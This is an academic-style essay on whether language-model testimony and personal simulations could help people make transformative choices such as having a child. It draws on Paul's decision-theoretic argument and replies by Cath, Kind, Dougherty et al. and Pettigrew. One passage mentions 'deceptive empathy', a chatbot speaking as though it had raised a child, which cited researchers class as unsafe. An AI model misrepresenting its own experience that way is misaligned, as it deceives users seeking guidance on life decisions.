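# Can AI testimony and simulation inform transformative choices?

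## What makes a choice transformative, and what it would take to inform it

In *Can You Trust an LLM with Your Life-Changing Decision?*, Cahyono and Subramanian (2025) put a set of 100 questions to several language models. In one, a person with no children says that having a child would bring them "immense joy" and asks, "Should I start trying now?" Others concern leaving a partner, quitting a job or fleeing a war. People also ask chatbots such questions outside research. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) covers about 639,000 conversations with the company's chatbot from March and April of that year. In roughly 6% of them, the user wanted to know what to do in their own life. Health and careers accounted for more than half of these requests, and parenting for a much smaller share.

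Users who ask such questions may want a verdict, or they may want information to help them reach their own. Cheng, Lam and colleagues (2026) draw this distinction in *LLMs as Oracles*. They worry about users seeking verdicts, partly because these personal questions have no agreed right answer and depend largely on missing facts and the user's own values. Asking for information seems safer, because a would-be parent lacks it and a program trained on much of what people have written about parenthood seems well placed to supply it.

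The philosopher L. A. Paul argues that this person cannot get the information they most want in advance. *What You Can't Expect When You're Expecting* (2015) argues that nobody can rationally choose to have a first child, or to stay childless, on the basis of what they think parenthood would be like for them. Her book *Transformative Experience* (2014) extends the argument to other large decisions and gave the subject its name.

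### Two kinds of transformation

Paul begins with a thought experiment by Frank Jackson. Mary is a brilliant neuroscientist who has spent her whole life in a black-and-white room. She has learned everything that the sciences can teach about light, the eye and the brain from black-and-white books and television. One day she leaves the room and sees something red. Jackson argues that she then learns what it is like to see red. He meant this as an objection to physicalism, the view that the physical facts are all the facts there are. Paul takes no side on physicalism. Whether Mary gains a new fact, a new ability or a new way of grasping an old fact, she could not have gained it while she stayed in the room.

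An experience is epistemically transformative when it teaches a person what it is like, which they could not have learned beforehand. The *Précis of “Transformative Experience”* makes explicit that the experience must be new to that person. The person also gains the ability to imagine situations that involve it. Many such experiences are trivial. People who have never tasted Vegemite, the salty Australian yeast spread, don't know what it tastes like, but not knowing doesn't trouble them.

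Paul thinks parenthood is as new to the childless as red is to Mary. Seeing and touching one's own newborn has no close counterpart in earlier life, and pregnancy, birth and early care bring hormonal changes that babysitting does not. Unlike tasting Vegemite, parenthood is usually also personally transformative, meaning that it changes a person's core preferences, values or sense of who they are. A new parent may care less about their career, or love their partner more or less than before. An experience can be new without changing a person in this way, and Paul allows that some people have a first child without becoming very different. She adds that prospective parents cannot know beforehand whether this will be true of them.

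A choice is transformative if at least one option leads to an experience that is transformative in both senses. In *Transformative Experience*, an encyclopedia entry for cognitive scientists, Crockett (2026) gives further examples of such experiences, including moving to a new country, going to war and falling in love, as well as some that people rarely choose, such as serious illness.

### Expected value and the missing numbers

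Why should ignorance of what something is like get in the way of choosing it? People choose under ignorance all the time, and decision theory, the formal study of rational choice, has a standard method for it. The chooser lists the possible outcomes of each option, gives each outcome a value and a probability, multiplies the two, and adds up the products. The sum is the option's expected value, and the rational choice is the option with the highest one. In symbols, for an option A with outcomes o₁, o₂ and so on:

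EV(A) = P(o₁ given A) × V(o₁) + P(o₂ given A) × V(o₂) + …

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* illustrates the method with a bet on a football game. A gambler has a 50% chance of winning $105 and a 50% chance of losing $100, so the bet's expected value is 0.5 × 105 + 0.5 × (−100) = $2.50. Declining has an expected value of $0, so a gambler who maximises expected value takes the bet.

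The values are harder for a would-be parent to determine, since they are not sums of money. Paul is concerned with subjective value, the value to a person of living through an experience, grounded in what it is like. This includes not only pleasure and pain but also what it is like to have the beliefs, desires and attachments that the experience brings. A chooser may also care about a child's effects on the environment and the family line, but Paul suspects that the subjective value of being a parent could be high or low enough to outweigh these effects.

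Suppose excellent records gave a particular person an 80% chance of being a delighted parent and a 20% chance of being a miserable one. If the delighted life has value *a* and the miserable one has value *b*, the expected value of having a child is 0.8*a* + 0.2*b*. Let the childless life be worth 5 on the same scale, and let *b* be −60. If *a* is 10, the expected value is −4 and the person should stay childless. If *a* is 40, it is 20 and the person should have the child. The decision changes even though the probabilities and the words "delighted" and "miserable" stay the same. Paul makes this point about Vegemite. Labelling an outcome "delicious" does not specify how intense the deliciousness would be, and she holds that one needs the experience to know that.

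Paul counts ordinary people's decisions as rational if the values they assign are roughly right and they have grounds for them. But she claims that childless people have no grounds for assigning even a rough value to being a parent, so a correct guess would be merely lucky. Decision rules designed for choosing without probabilities don't solve this problem. Maximin, for instance, recommends the option whose worst outcome is least bad, so applying it still requires knowing how bad the worst outcomes are.

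### The argument step by step

Dougherty, Horowitz and Sliwa (2015), in *Expecting the Unexpected*, reject Paul's conclusion, but they have given the clearest statement of how she gets there. In their reconstruction the argument has five steps, of which four are premises. Slightly simplified, it runs:

1. In some life decisions, including the decision whether to become a parent, an option may lead to an experience that would be epistemically transformative for the chooser.
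2. If an experience would be epistemically transformative for someone, that person does not know beforehand what it would be like.
3. Someone who does not know what an experience is like cannot rationally judge the subjective value of an outcome that consists in having it.
4. Someone who cannot rationally judge the subjective value of such an outcome cannot rationally choose between options when one of them leads there.
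5. Therefore, there are life decisions, parenthood among them, that people cannot make rationally.

The conclusion follows from the premises. Premise 2 is little more than the definition of "epistemically transformative", and Dougherty and colleagues find premise 4 highly plausible. Premise 1 is also hard to deny, but it covers far more than one might expect. Someone who accepts a first date must allow some small chance that it will lead to parenthood, so that choice already has a possible outcome of unknown value. Without restrictions, the argument would imply that people can't rationally accept dates. Paul's later work limits it to high-stakes choices, in which the chooser's preferences may also change.

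That leaves premise 3, which Dougherty and colleagues call the "crucial step", from not knowing what an experience is like to not being able to judge what it is worth. Paul's reason is that the worth depends on how the experience feels. It may, but worth and feel are still different things. In an example from Dougherty and colleagues, a spoonful of sugar is worth more to Mary, who has a sweet tooth, than to her guard, who would rather have something salty. Even if worth does depend on feel, it doesn't follow that a person must know the feel to estimate the worth. The price of a house depends on the state of its foundations, yet a buyer who has never seen them can learn a good deal about the price from what neighbouring houses sold for. The main dispute between Dougherty and colleagues and Paul is whether other people's reports can inform a person about the value of an experience in the same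 way.

In step 5, Paul criticizes only one way of deciding whether to have a child, in which a person imagines life with a child, assigns the imagined life a subjective value and chooses accordingly. In a passage of her book that Rushton quotes in *Reading L.A. Paul's Transformative Experience*, she denies that the lesson is that having a child is always irrational. The argument does not apply to couples who once had children because they needed help on the farm, since they did not decide this way. It applies to modern couples because, as Paul observes, the culture now expects them to ask themselves what they would find fulfilling.

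### Four things a chooser may want to know

"I don't know whether to have a child" can express several kinds of ignorance. In *Transformative Experiences and the Equivocation Objection*, the philosopher Yuri Cath summarises Paul and distinguishes not knowing what the experience would feel like from not knowing what subjective value it would have. Personal transformation adds two more kinds of ignorance.

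Mary in her room does not know what it is like to see colour. Similarly, a childless person may know what nappies cost and how many hours new parents sleep on average without knowing what it is like to be a parent.

How good the experience would be is a separate question. To answer it, the chooser needs some idea of which experience is coming, since parenthood may begin in elation or in postnatal depression, and some idea of what each would be worth. Dougherty and colleagues point out that uncertainty about which experience is coming is not specific to new experiences. Someone looking at a grey sky does not know whether the walk home will be wet or dry, though both kinds of walk are familiar. Expected value is designed to handle this kind of uncertainty.

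Another question is how the experience would change the chooser's values. Paul mentions that a person whose present preferences count against parenthood might have a child and come to have preferences that favour it. Such a change may seem odd from the inside, but it is an ordinary matter of fact that researchers can study by following people before and after they become parents. If 95% of new parents wished they were childless again, to use an invented figure from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, then someone with no reason to think themselves unusual should expect to wish the same.

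Whose values should decide is not a factual question in that way. A woman who puts her work before everything might somehow know for certain that, as a mother, she would put her child first and be glad of it. No forecast could add to what she knows about her future preferences, but she would still have to decide whether to choose by her present ranking or her future one. Standard decision theory works from present preferences and, as Dougherty and colleagues concede, does not specify how much weight future ones deserve.

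A choice is informable to the extent that evidence available beforehand can support a reasonable estimate of what matters to it. The same choice can be highly informable in one of these four respects and barely informable in another, so a tool that helps with one question may be useless for the next. For example, a survey of ten thousand parents might improve readers' estimates of how good parenthood would be without helping them understand how it feels, while a month of night feeds for a sister's baby might do the reverse.

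### Two uses of a language model

Developers train a large language model on a very large body of text to predict the next word, or part of a word, in a passage. Further training, on examples and ratings of good answers, turns the model into a chatbot that follows instructions. Many chatbots can also search the web and read documents that users give them. What a chatbot produces about parenthood therefore derives from what people have written about it. A well-known criticism, which *Irresponsible Counselors* (2026) repeats from Bender and colleagues, is that such models are "stochastic parrots", which reproduce the patterns of language without understanding it. Whether or not that is fair, no chatbot has brought up a child. If testimony means what people who have had an experience say about it, a chatbot that talks as if it had brought up a child is not giving its own testimony or anyone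 else's. Cahyono and Subramanian class such talk as "deceptive empathy" and count it as unsafe chatbot behavior.

A chatbot can, however, pass on the testimony of others. It can go through more accounts by parents than anyone could read in a lifetime and pick out those by people whose age, income or earlier doubts resemble the user's. This testimony bears most directly on how good the experience would be and how it would change the user's values, because the people who gave it have been through it. It is harder to say whether reading these accounts could also teach a childless person something of what parenthood is like.

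The other use is to simulate the user. A personal simulation, or AI SIM, is a model that has been given or trained on one person's data (letters, interviews, answers to questionnaires) so that it answers as that person might. A user could ask their simulation to speak as the parent of a five-year-old. This is attractive because the user wants to know how parenthood would suit them in particular, and thousands of strangers can address that only indirectly.

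Paul considered something like a perfect informant. Suppose a person had an exact physical duplicate, who had a child and then came back to explain what values the original should assign to the outcomes. Paul grants that the original could then use decision theory in the normal way, though she sets the case aside as science fiction. In a footnote she adds that the duplicate's report would probably still not be enough for the original to know what having a child is like. So even on Paul's view, a person could learn the value of an experience from a good enough informant without learning what it feels like, and the obstacle is the shortage of such informants. A personal simulation is a much weaker informant, because the duplicate is reporting on a child she has had, whereas the model's output is a prediction of what someone would say about a life that nobody has led. Even the duplicate would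 have come back a parent, perhaps with a parent's values, and the original would still have to decide how far to be guided by them.

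## Learning what an experience is like from being told about it

The philosopher David Lewis thought that having an experience is very nearly the only way to learn what it is like. Someone who has never smelled a skunk does not know what the smell is like, and he thought no course of lessons about skunks would change that. In *What Experience Teaches*, Lewis (1988) argues that this person lacks the abilities to remember, imagine and recognise the experience, rather than knowledge of a fact. Lessons supply information, and information alone seldom gives anyone an ability, just as reading a manual seldom teaches anyone to swim.

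Lewis (1983), in *Postscript to "Mad Pain and Martian Pain"*, had already illustrated the idea with two machines in one casing. One stores what people tell it and uses that store to answer questions. The other makes a template of each pattern it encounters and uses the template to recognise the pattern later. We have no reason to expect the combined device to make templates from stored descriptions. Given a full description of a pattern it has never encountered, it lacks no information but still cannot recognise the pattern. Lewis suggests that people might be rather like this device. He also mentions that someone who knows the taste of Vegemite can predict, by imagining it, whether they would eat a second helping of Vegemite ice cream. This ability bears directly on choice.

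Paul accepts much of this. She thinks no one can learn what a truly new kind of experience is like from stories, testimony or theories, and she applies the point well beyond tastes and smells. For example, a man who has always lived in a rich Western country cannot know what it is like to be an impoverished woman in Ethiopia, and she cannot know what his life is like if she has spent her whole life in one village. This matters for choice because Paul thinks people judge the subjective value of a future experience by imagining it.

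People seem able to learn something about what an experience is like without having it, and much writing would be pointless if they couldn't. Karl Marlantes, a Vietnam War veteran, wrote *What It Is Like to Go to War* partly for young people who might enlist and for politicians who might send them. Women publish accounts of giving birth, and patients publish accounts of their illnesses. One collection from 2003 contains 148 first-person reports of experiences, including shark bites. The philosopher Nancy Sherman has never been to war, but she has interviewed hundreds of veterans about it. She presumably knows more about what war is like than someone who has never thought about it.

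In *Knowing What It Is Like and Testimony*, Cath (2018) tries to explain how both attitudes can be right. Paul suggests in a footnote that such accounts teach readers something other than what the experience is like, though she finds it hard to say what. Cath doubts that this can explain why people write and read them. He also thinks people can have a duty to learn what others' lives are like. In his later example, someone whose partner has a disability ought to try to find out what living with it is like. Such a duty would make little sense if the attempt were bound to fail.

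### Gold, silver and bronze

Cath's solution starts from grammar. "She knows what it is like to go to war" resembles "she knows where the best coffee is" and "she knows when the game will begin". In each sentence a question follows the verb "knows", and on a widely held theory the sentence is true if the person knows an answer to that question. To know where the best coffee is, one must know of some place that the best coffee is there. Following the philosopher Daniel Stoljar, Cath takes an answer to "What is it like to go to war?" to have this form:

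*w* is a way it feels to go to war,

where *w* stands for some way of feeling. A veteran can state answers of this form, and listeners who trust the veteran can come to know them.

It still sounds wrong to say that the listeners now know what war is like. Cath finds the same oddity in knowing where something is and knowing how to do something. Suppose someone shows a woman who has never been to Norwich a photograph of the inside of a café and tells her that it serves the best flat white in the city. She now knows that this café has the best flat white, but she could not find it. Or suppose someone points at a cyclist and truthfully tells her that this is a way to ride a bicycle. She believes it but still cannot ride. In both cases she has a correct answer, but not in the way people usually want when they ask where something is or how to do it.

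People who want to know what an experience is like usually want what Cath calls a phenomenal way of knowing, based on their own acquaintance with how it feels. Mary, in her black-and-white room, could observe the brain of someone seeing red and learn that the state she observes is how seeing red feels, but she would not know this in a phenomenal way. So Lewis and Paul are right that words cannot pass on phenomenal knowledge of a new experience, but Marlantes's readers are also right that they learn truths about how war feels.

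This leaves a wide gap between the veteran and the reader. To fill it Cath borrows a case from the philosopher Kendall Walton. Oscar is exploring a cave, and Emily, imagining herself in his place, begins to feel panicked. She can then think more than that Oscar is panicked. She can think that he feels like *this*, using her own panic as a sample of his. Cath accordingly distinguishes three grades of knowledge that *w* is a way it feels to go to war:

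- In gold knowledge, the person's grasp of *w* comes from attending to their own experiences of going to war.
- In silver knowledge, it comes from attending to experiences of their own that are different from going to war but relevantly similar.
- In bronze knowledge, the person knows that *w* is a way it feels to go to war, but not in a phenomenal way.

His main example is an ambulance officer who has never been to war. By talking with veterans and reading Marlantes and Sherman, she learns that some of what soldiers feel resembles what she has felt at work, facing people who were badly injured, traumatised and sometimes violent. She calls those feelings to mind, picks out the aspects that the veterans' accounts have made relevant, and judges that going to war feels, in part, like this, which gives her silver knowledge. She needed the veterans to know which of her memories bear on war, but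 their words alone would have left her with bronze. Cath (2024), in *Knowing What It Is Like*, says that testimony can pass on bronze knowledge, which can guide a person's attempts to reach silver, but that silver requires abilities words cannot transmit.

Knowledge also varies within each grade. Silver knowledge is closer to gold when the two experiences have more in common. Bronze knowledge grows with the number of truths a person knows, so someone who has studied soldiers' elation and comradeship as well as their guilt and shame knows more of what war is like than someone who has studied only the guilt and shame. In practice, silver knowledge can sometimes be better than gold. A person with vivid imagery who has only seen a photograph of a room may imagine it better than someone who has been there many times but forms no mental images. First-hand knowledge can also fade. Cath (2024), in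 *Knowing what it is like and the three "Rs"*, cites the philosopher Montero, who remembers that labour pains hurt but not what they felt like.

Faulkner (2021), in *Communicating your point of view*, rejects the bronze grade. He argues that speakers can pass on knowledge only if they could, in principle, state grounds that would let the listener know the thing at first hand. A physicist who says that E = mc² could do this, but a mother who says what birth was like could not, because her grounds are visible only from her own point of view and putting them into words makes them more objective. A listener may still come to know what it was like by starting from what she says and trying to imagine her point of view. Faulkner holds that a listener who succeeds has the same knowledge as the mother, while one who has only her description has no knowledge of this kind. For someone making a choice,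 the two accounts have much the same practical implication, that words help most when they prompt the listener to imagine the experience by drawing on what they have already lived through.

### Where Paul's argument shifts

Cath uses the grades against the central part of Paul's argument, which he reduces to two premises and a conclusion:

1. The knowledge premise: only people who have had a child know what it is like to have one.
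2. The value premise: only people who know what it is like to have a child can judge, even approximately, the subjective value of the experience.
3. Therefore, only people who have had a child can judge that value, even approximately.

The phrase "know what it is like" occurs in both premises, and the conclusion follows only if it means the same in each. If it means gold knowledge, the knowledge premise is trivially true, since gold knowledge of parenthood by definition comes from being a parent. But the value premise then requires gold knowledge for even a rough estimate of value, which is far from obvious. If the phrase means silver knowledge, the value premise is plausible, because it is natural to think that judging an experience requires some feeling for it. But the knowledge premise is then false, because silver knowledge by definition comes from other experiences. The argument seems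 sound only to a reader who equivocates, taking the phrase in the gold sense in the knowledge premise and the silver sense in the value premise.

Dougherty and colleagues dispute the claim that people need some grasp of how an experience feels to judge its worth. Cath largely need not dispute this claim, because people may be able to gain some grasp of how parenthood feels before they become parents.

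In his later paper, Cath supports this with what he calls the modelling argument. Stephanie has been on holiday to the Isle of Skye many times and is deciding whether to go again. Paul allows that Stephanie can imagine another holiday there and judge its value. But the holiday she imagines lacks much of the detail of a real one, just as picturing a familiar face falls short of seeing it. Similarly, the parent of an eight-year-old has only an imperfect sense of how it felt to hold a newborn. Cath argues that if imperfect models built from memories of the same experience are good enough for judging value, then imperfect models built from similar experiences could in principle be good enough too.

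The qualification "in principle" matters because the modelling argument shows that imperfection alone does not disqualify a model, but not that any particular model is accurate enough. Stephanie's model leaves things out, but what it keeps comes from Skye. A childless person's model of parenthood may also include things that don't belong, and they have no memory of being a parent to check it against.

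How accurate the estimate has to be depends on the choice. Suppose again that a person has an 80% chance of being a delighted parent and a 20% chance of being a miserable one, and that the childless life is worth 5 and the miserable one −60. Having a child has the higher expected value whenever the delighted life is worth more than 21.25, because 0.8 × 21.25 − 0.2 × 60 = 5. If this person can tell from similar experiences only that the delighted life would be worth between 30 and 50, that is enough to decide, but a range of 10 to 40 would be too wide because it includes values on both sides of 21.25.

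### Replies on Paul's behalf

Cath considers several ways Paul could defend the claim that only gold knowledge is enough. One is to argue that past experiences have too little in common with the new one. Cath accepts this where the new experience involves a sense that the person lacks. Paul describes a blind saxophonist who has one chance to have surgery that would let him see. Nothing he has heard or touched would let him build a useful model of a sunset. But the reply fails for most of Paul's examples, including parenthood, going to war and changing careers, because they don't involve a new sense.

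A subtler defence is that parenthood overlaps with earlier life, but the parts that do not overlap matter most. Paul's examples of these parts include the first touch of one's newborn, the effects of hormones, and a special and intense parental love. Cath answers that none of these feelings is essential to being a parent, and that even a distinctive feeling shares features with others. Someone who has cared for an ageing parent or a younger brother has felt love and concern that resemble a parent's. Harman (2015), in *Transformative Experiences and Reliance on Moral Testimony*, also denies that parenthood is unimaginable beforehand, drawing on her experience of looking after her younger sister. Paul replied that this sounds like alloparenting, the care of a child by someone other than its parents, which is itself a type of parenting. Cath points out that similar experiences that nobody would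 call parenting could still teach something about it.

This defence seems stronger than Cath allows. He shows that a childless person can get some idea of what parental love is like from feelings they have already had, but not how accurate that idea is. If that love is what makes parenthood worth 40 rather than 10, a moderate error about its strength could reverse the decision.

Paul could also say that the chooser needs to know what it would be like to raise their particular child. Cath agrees that nobody can know that in advance. But a person can still compare having a child in general with having none. The same requirement would also rule out Stephanie's next trip to Skye, since no two holidays there are alike.

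It may also be a problem that other people can only show the chooser what parenthood is like for them, since it could be different for her. People do differ in this way. For example, someone with claustrophobia may hate caving while her friend enjoys it. But a claustrophobic person who has never been in a cave can still predict from her experience of lifts that caving would suit her badly. Cath adds that experiences also follow patterns across people, since otherwise parents would find little comfort in support groups.

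Paul often writes of the first-person perspective, and Cath asks whether it could help her argument. If it means the viewpoint built into an experience, like the camera angle in an action film, it is not hard to imagine, because it varies little from one experience to another. If it means the thought "this is how it feels for *me*", a person can form a partial version of that thought from similar experiences. The only thought a person cannot form without having the experience is "this is how it feels for me now", and that thought is lost when the experience ends. If judging value required it, even parents could not judge the value of parenthood in retrospect.

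Cath thinks that only the defence from missing senses succeeds, and that it covers few of the cases Paul discusses. He proposes that philosophers stop treating transformative experiences as a fixed class. On his view, whether an experience would be transformative depends on how well a particular person can model it at the time. Parenthood might be transformative for an only child who has never looked after anyone, and much less so for the eldest of six.

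### How far imagination reaches

All this assumes that people can use experiences they have had to work out what unfamiliar ones are like. The philosopher Amy Kind (2018) defends that assumption in *What Imagination Teaches*. Lewis held that people gain the ability to imagine an experience by having it, but Kind argues that they can sometimes come to know what an experience is like by imagining it, using a method she calls imaginative scaffolding. For example, a hiker who has never walked a certain desert trail recalls other trails, adds an oasis she has seen in pictures, removes what does not fit and adjusts the rest.

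She also argues that imagining is a skill, and that beginners' failures do not show what experts can do. The inventor Nikola Tesla designed machines in his head and gave workmen the measurements without making a drawing. The animal scientist Temple Grandin ran her cattle-handling equipment in imagination, with different breeds and in different weather, before building it. Most people spend only a few minutes trying to imagine parental love before deciding that it can't be done. Kind recommends treating it like any other hard skill, by breaking it into parts, practising them and building on them.

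Tesla and Grandin could build the machine and see whether it worked, and people usually improve at a skill through that kind of correction. The comparison is weaker for parental love, because nobody can check an imagined feeling of it before becoming a parent. Kind reports that when she has presented the paper, occasional listeners have said that they seriously tried to imagine parental love beforehand and got it pretty much right. That is mildly encouraging, but only a few people volunteered this, and they were comparing a present feeling with their memory of an old guess.

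Scaffolding should work best when the new experience is close to old ones. Suppose, to use an example that is not Kind's, that a woman who speaks only English wonders what it would be like to move somewhere she would have to speak Portuguese. She has had words stuck on the tip of her tongue, lost the thread of a conversation in a noisy bar and laughed at a joke a second after everyone else. People who have made such a move could tell her that the first months feel like the noisy bar all day long, and that for a while she will be less funny than she is at home. She can imagine the feeling she remembers lasting all day, and add the tiredness. Her memories give her a starting point for imagining the move, though she may misjudge how tired she will be.

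A magnetic sense, like the one some birds use to navigate, is a different matter. She could learn which way it pulls, what triggers it and whether those who have it enjoy it, but all of that would be bronze. Kind concedes that people probably cannot imagine having such a sense, though she is reluctant to rule it out. Untrained listeners hear a chord as a single sound, while trained musicians can hear its separate notes and can imagine an unfamiliar chord when someone names them. The philosopher Paul Churchland has suggested that colour sensations may have a hidden structure too. If so, even Mary might be able to work up to imagining red from what she has seen. Kind admits that this involves a lot of ifs. Cath accepts that if some experiences are "atomic", with no parts to share with any other, Lewis's rule may hold for them.

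Parenthood is much closer to the second language than to the magnetic sense. It lasts for years and has many parts, and most adults have experienced worry, broken sleep and tenderness in some form. But knowing the parts does not guarantee knowing the whole, because feelings can alter one another. Cath has eaten kiwifruit and has walked down Sydney Road in Melbourne, so he is confident that he knows roughly what it would be like to do both at once, although he never has. He would not say the same of doing both on psychedelic drugs, which he has never taken and which could change everything else about the walk. Critics could say that a newborn changes the rest of life in a similar way. Cath answers that people who have had an experience can at least warn others that its parts combine in unexpected ways.

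Testimony and simulation can also give people the wrong idea of what an experience is like. In Cath's example, an American's Australian friends tell him falsehoods about Vegemite for fun, and he imagines a sweet spread that tastes of liquorice. In a more serious case from 2017, an Australian charity had chief executives put on virtual reality headsets that simulated being homeless. Critics objected that the wearers, unlike homeless people, knew it would soon be over and could stop at any time. The philosopher Helen Ngo argues that white users of simulations of everyday racism may conclude that the incidents are not so bad, because the incidents feel different to them than to someone who has faced a lifetime of them. Cath thinks that simulations may still teach people something if they share enough with the real experience. But a misleading simulation can be worse than none, because the user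 mistakes a vivid feeling for knowledge.

Someone can therefore learn what a new experience is like from a book, a headset or a language model only if it connects the experience to something they have already felt. It should also explain how the two differ. Telling would-be parents that the first year is exhausting and wonderful adds a little to their bronze knowledge. If one of them has nursed a sick relative, it would help more to explain which of those nights resemble nights with a newborn, and how they differ. The blind saxophonist has no memory of sight to draw on, however good the description.

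## Estimating an experience's value from other people's reports

Someone who has never spent a year in solitary confinement does not know what it is like, but can be sure it would be bad. Dougherty and colleagues use this case, along with prolonged labour and torture, to show that people can judge an experience's value without knowing how it feels. A person offered a couple of dollars to undergo torture should refuse, and does not need what Cath calls gold knowledge of torture to see why.

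*Transformative experience and the shark problem* (2020) points out that Paul accepts that people can judge being eaten alive by sharks to be worse than certain other outcomes without grasping what it would be like. The paper argues that her view leaves an implausible gap between being eaten by sharks, which people can assess from outside, and parenthood, which they can't assess at all. It seems more natural to expect a range of cases in between, where outside evidence supports better or worse estimates.

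### Testimony, behaviour and resemblance

Dougherty and colleagues describe three sources of such evidence. The most obvious is testimony. In their example, Mary, still in her black-and-white room, reads a flyer for a funfair with an attraction called the Mystery Closet, which gives customers an experience that almost none of them will have had before. Thousands have gone in, all of them said they greatly valued the experience, and entry is free. Mary has no idea what happens in the closet, but if she could get to the funfair, she should obviously go in.

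Most testimony is less unanimous. In another of their examples, Mary reads that half of the people who eat durian, a strong-smelling Asian fruit, quite like the taste and half find it slightly nauseating. She has quite liked some foods and felt slightly sick after others, so she can put a value on each outcome. Suppose a taste she quite likes is worth 4 to her, slight nausea is worth −2, and leaving the fruit alone is worth 0. Then:

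EV(eating durian) = 0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × (−2) = 1

Mary should try it if she simply maximises expected value, though Dougherty and colleagues think she should decline if she is averse to risk.

Dougherty and colleagues also give a more realistic version. A guidebook says that many people consider durian a delicacy while a minority find it disgusting, a pen pal calls it the "king of fruits", and the prison guards say it is no big deal. If enjoying durian is worth 4 and being disgusted by it is worth −6, the expected value of eating it is 3 when 90% of people like it, 1 when 70% do, and about −1 when only a bare majority do. The guidebook does not say how large the majority is, and Mary can only guess how much pleasure the pen pal has in mind. Dougherty and colleagues accept that such evidence may not support precise numbers, but they point out that the same difficulty arises in choices that involve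 nothing new, and that some philosophers handle it with ranges of probabilities.

People's behaviour is also evidence of how good an experience is for them. Anyone watching a dog run across a beach wagging its tail can tell that it is enjoying itself, though nobody knows what it is like to be a dog. A lifelong teetotaller can see that a drunk friend is having a good time. This works best for moods that show at the time. Watching a father at the playground tells us little about whether fatherhood has been good for him over ten years. People's decisions to have children are also weak evidence that parenthood is valuable, because, if Paul is right, they did not know what it would be worth to them when they chose. The decision to have a second child is better evidence, since those parents know what having the first was like.

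The third source is resemblance to the chooser's past experiences. If soy sauce, parmesan and anchovies have always revolted Mary, and she reads that Vegemite is intensely salty and savoury, she can infer that she will probably dislike it. A childless kindergarten teacher who enjoys caring for children, and doesn't much mind the unpleasant parts, has some reason to expect to value parenthood. Unlike the other two sources, this one concerns the chooser's own tastes, so it can help them judge whether they will react like the majority or the minority.

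Harman argues that even if nobody could imagine parenthood beforehand, a woman could still choose rationally by relying on testimony about its value. She considers that parents' testimony might mislead because parents can reasonably be glad that their children exist even if having them made their own lives worse, and may mistake this gladness for evidence that parenthood was good for them. Harman grants that this can happen, but holds that it is generally reasonable to trust what people say about the value of their lives. The risk must depend partly on the question asked. Parents could easily make this mistake when asked "Are you glad you had her?", but researchers can largely avoid the problem by asking people how satisfied they are with their lives and only later sorting them into parents and non-parents.

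### Are statistics about others enough to act on?

*Transformative experience and the knowledge norms for action* (Pettigrew, 2017) shows how conflicting testimony can enter an expected-value calculation. The chooser replaces the single outcome "I become a parent", whose value they don't know, with several outcomes, such as "I become a parent and it is worth 10 to me" and "I become a parent and it is worth 3 to me". Each outcome's description now includes its value, so the chooser only needs the probability of each.

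In his simplified example, 10% of parents assign parenthood a value of 10, 60% assign it 3 and 30% assign it −12. A man is considering whether to apply to adopt a child, and is certain that his application would succeed. If he adopts these percentages as his own probabilities, the expected value of applying is:

0.1 × 10 + 0.6 × 3 + 0.3 × (−12) = −0.8

If he values staying childless at −2, he should apply. The scale's zero point is arbitrary, so a negative number doesn't necessarily mean that he is unhappy.

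The philosopher Sarah Moss, whose argument Pettigrew sets out, replies that these probabilities are not a good enough basis for such a decision, because a probability gives someone a reason to act only if they know it. In her view, a belief that something is 30% likely can amount to knowledge or fall short of it, just as a belief that it is raining can. Suppose someone knows that about 0.7% of living people will die in the next year, and therefore gives a new acquaintance, a 35-year-old man, a 0.7% chance of dying. The death rate among 35-year-old men may be quite different, and unless the person can rule that out, Moss says, they do not know that the chance is 0.7%.

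The difficulty is finding the right reference class, the group of similar people whose outcomes are used to predict one person's. The would-be adopter belongs to the classes of future parents, adoptive parents, fathers and people with his degree of family support, and the value of parenthood may differ between them. Moss thinks that people can ignore alternative classes when little is at stake, as in a choice between Vegemite and Marmite, but not when deciding whether to become a parent.

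Pettigrew agrees that the man should not simply copy a figure for all parents, and adds that probabilities formed in that way are not even justified. But the man can do better without discovering the true figure for people like him, by including his uncertainty about it in the calculation. In Pettigrew's example, the man is moderately anxious and thinks that this may affect how he would value parenthood. Suppose he thinks it equally likely that anxious parents are like parents in general or that only 5% of them assign parenthood a value of 10, 45% assign it 3 and 50% assign it −12. Averaging the two possibilities gives him probabilities of 7.5%, 52.5% and 40%. The expected value of applying then falls to about −2.5, which is below −2, so he should not apply.

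Moss could answer that some trait he has never thought of may matter more than anxiety. Pettigrew replies that this standard is too demanding. Under it, hardly anyone could know that rain is at least 50% likely, because hardly anyone knows all the causes of rain. A doctor with trial results showing that a treatment cures 98% of patients would face the same objection, since her patient might belong to a group that responds differently. So even if Moss is right, her objection is not specific to transformative choices, whereas Paul's was meant to be.

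Pettigrew seems right that people can act on less than Moss requires. Someone who waits for better statistics stays childless in the meantime, which is one of the options they were trying to assess. But the adoption example also supports part of Moss's case. A guess about anxious parents changed the man's decision, and he would do well to learn more about them before relying on it.

### Accuracy and authenticity

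Paul objects to where such probabilities come from, though she does not deny that a chooser could form them. She imagines Sally, who has always thought that a child would make her happy but decides against having one only because the evidence suggests she will be better off without. She also imagines Anne, who has always expected to be miserable as a mother but has a child because the evidence points to the opposite. Paul finds both ways of deciding bizarre. In a passage from her book that Pettigrew quotes, she warns against "a future determined by Big Data or Big Morality".

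Villiger (2026), in *AI-assisted rational decision-making*, describes Paul's view that such predictions give an outcome's value to the average member of the population studied, not to the person choosing. That person is then cut off from the values that guide the decision, because those values are not their own. Paul calls this epistemic alienation.

This objection could be about accuracy, that the average parent's values are a poor guide to Sally's, or about authenticity, that Sally should not decide this way even if the guide is good. We can separate the two by supposing that the prediction for Sally is certain to be right and asking what is still wrong with relying on it.

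Much of the objection disappears. Paul was willing to let a chooser rely on the report of an exact physical duplicate. She has also told Dougherty and colleagues that it can be rational to accept testimony in the Mystery Closet and simple durian cases. She told them the special problem is that people often differ widely in the value they assign to a transformative experience. That is a problem of accuracy, and it comes in degrees. Using statistics also doesn't require anyone to think of themselves as average. No parent in the adoption example values parenthood at −0.8. That number summarises a gamble between three values, and the man knows that only one of them would be his.

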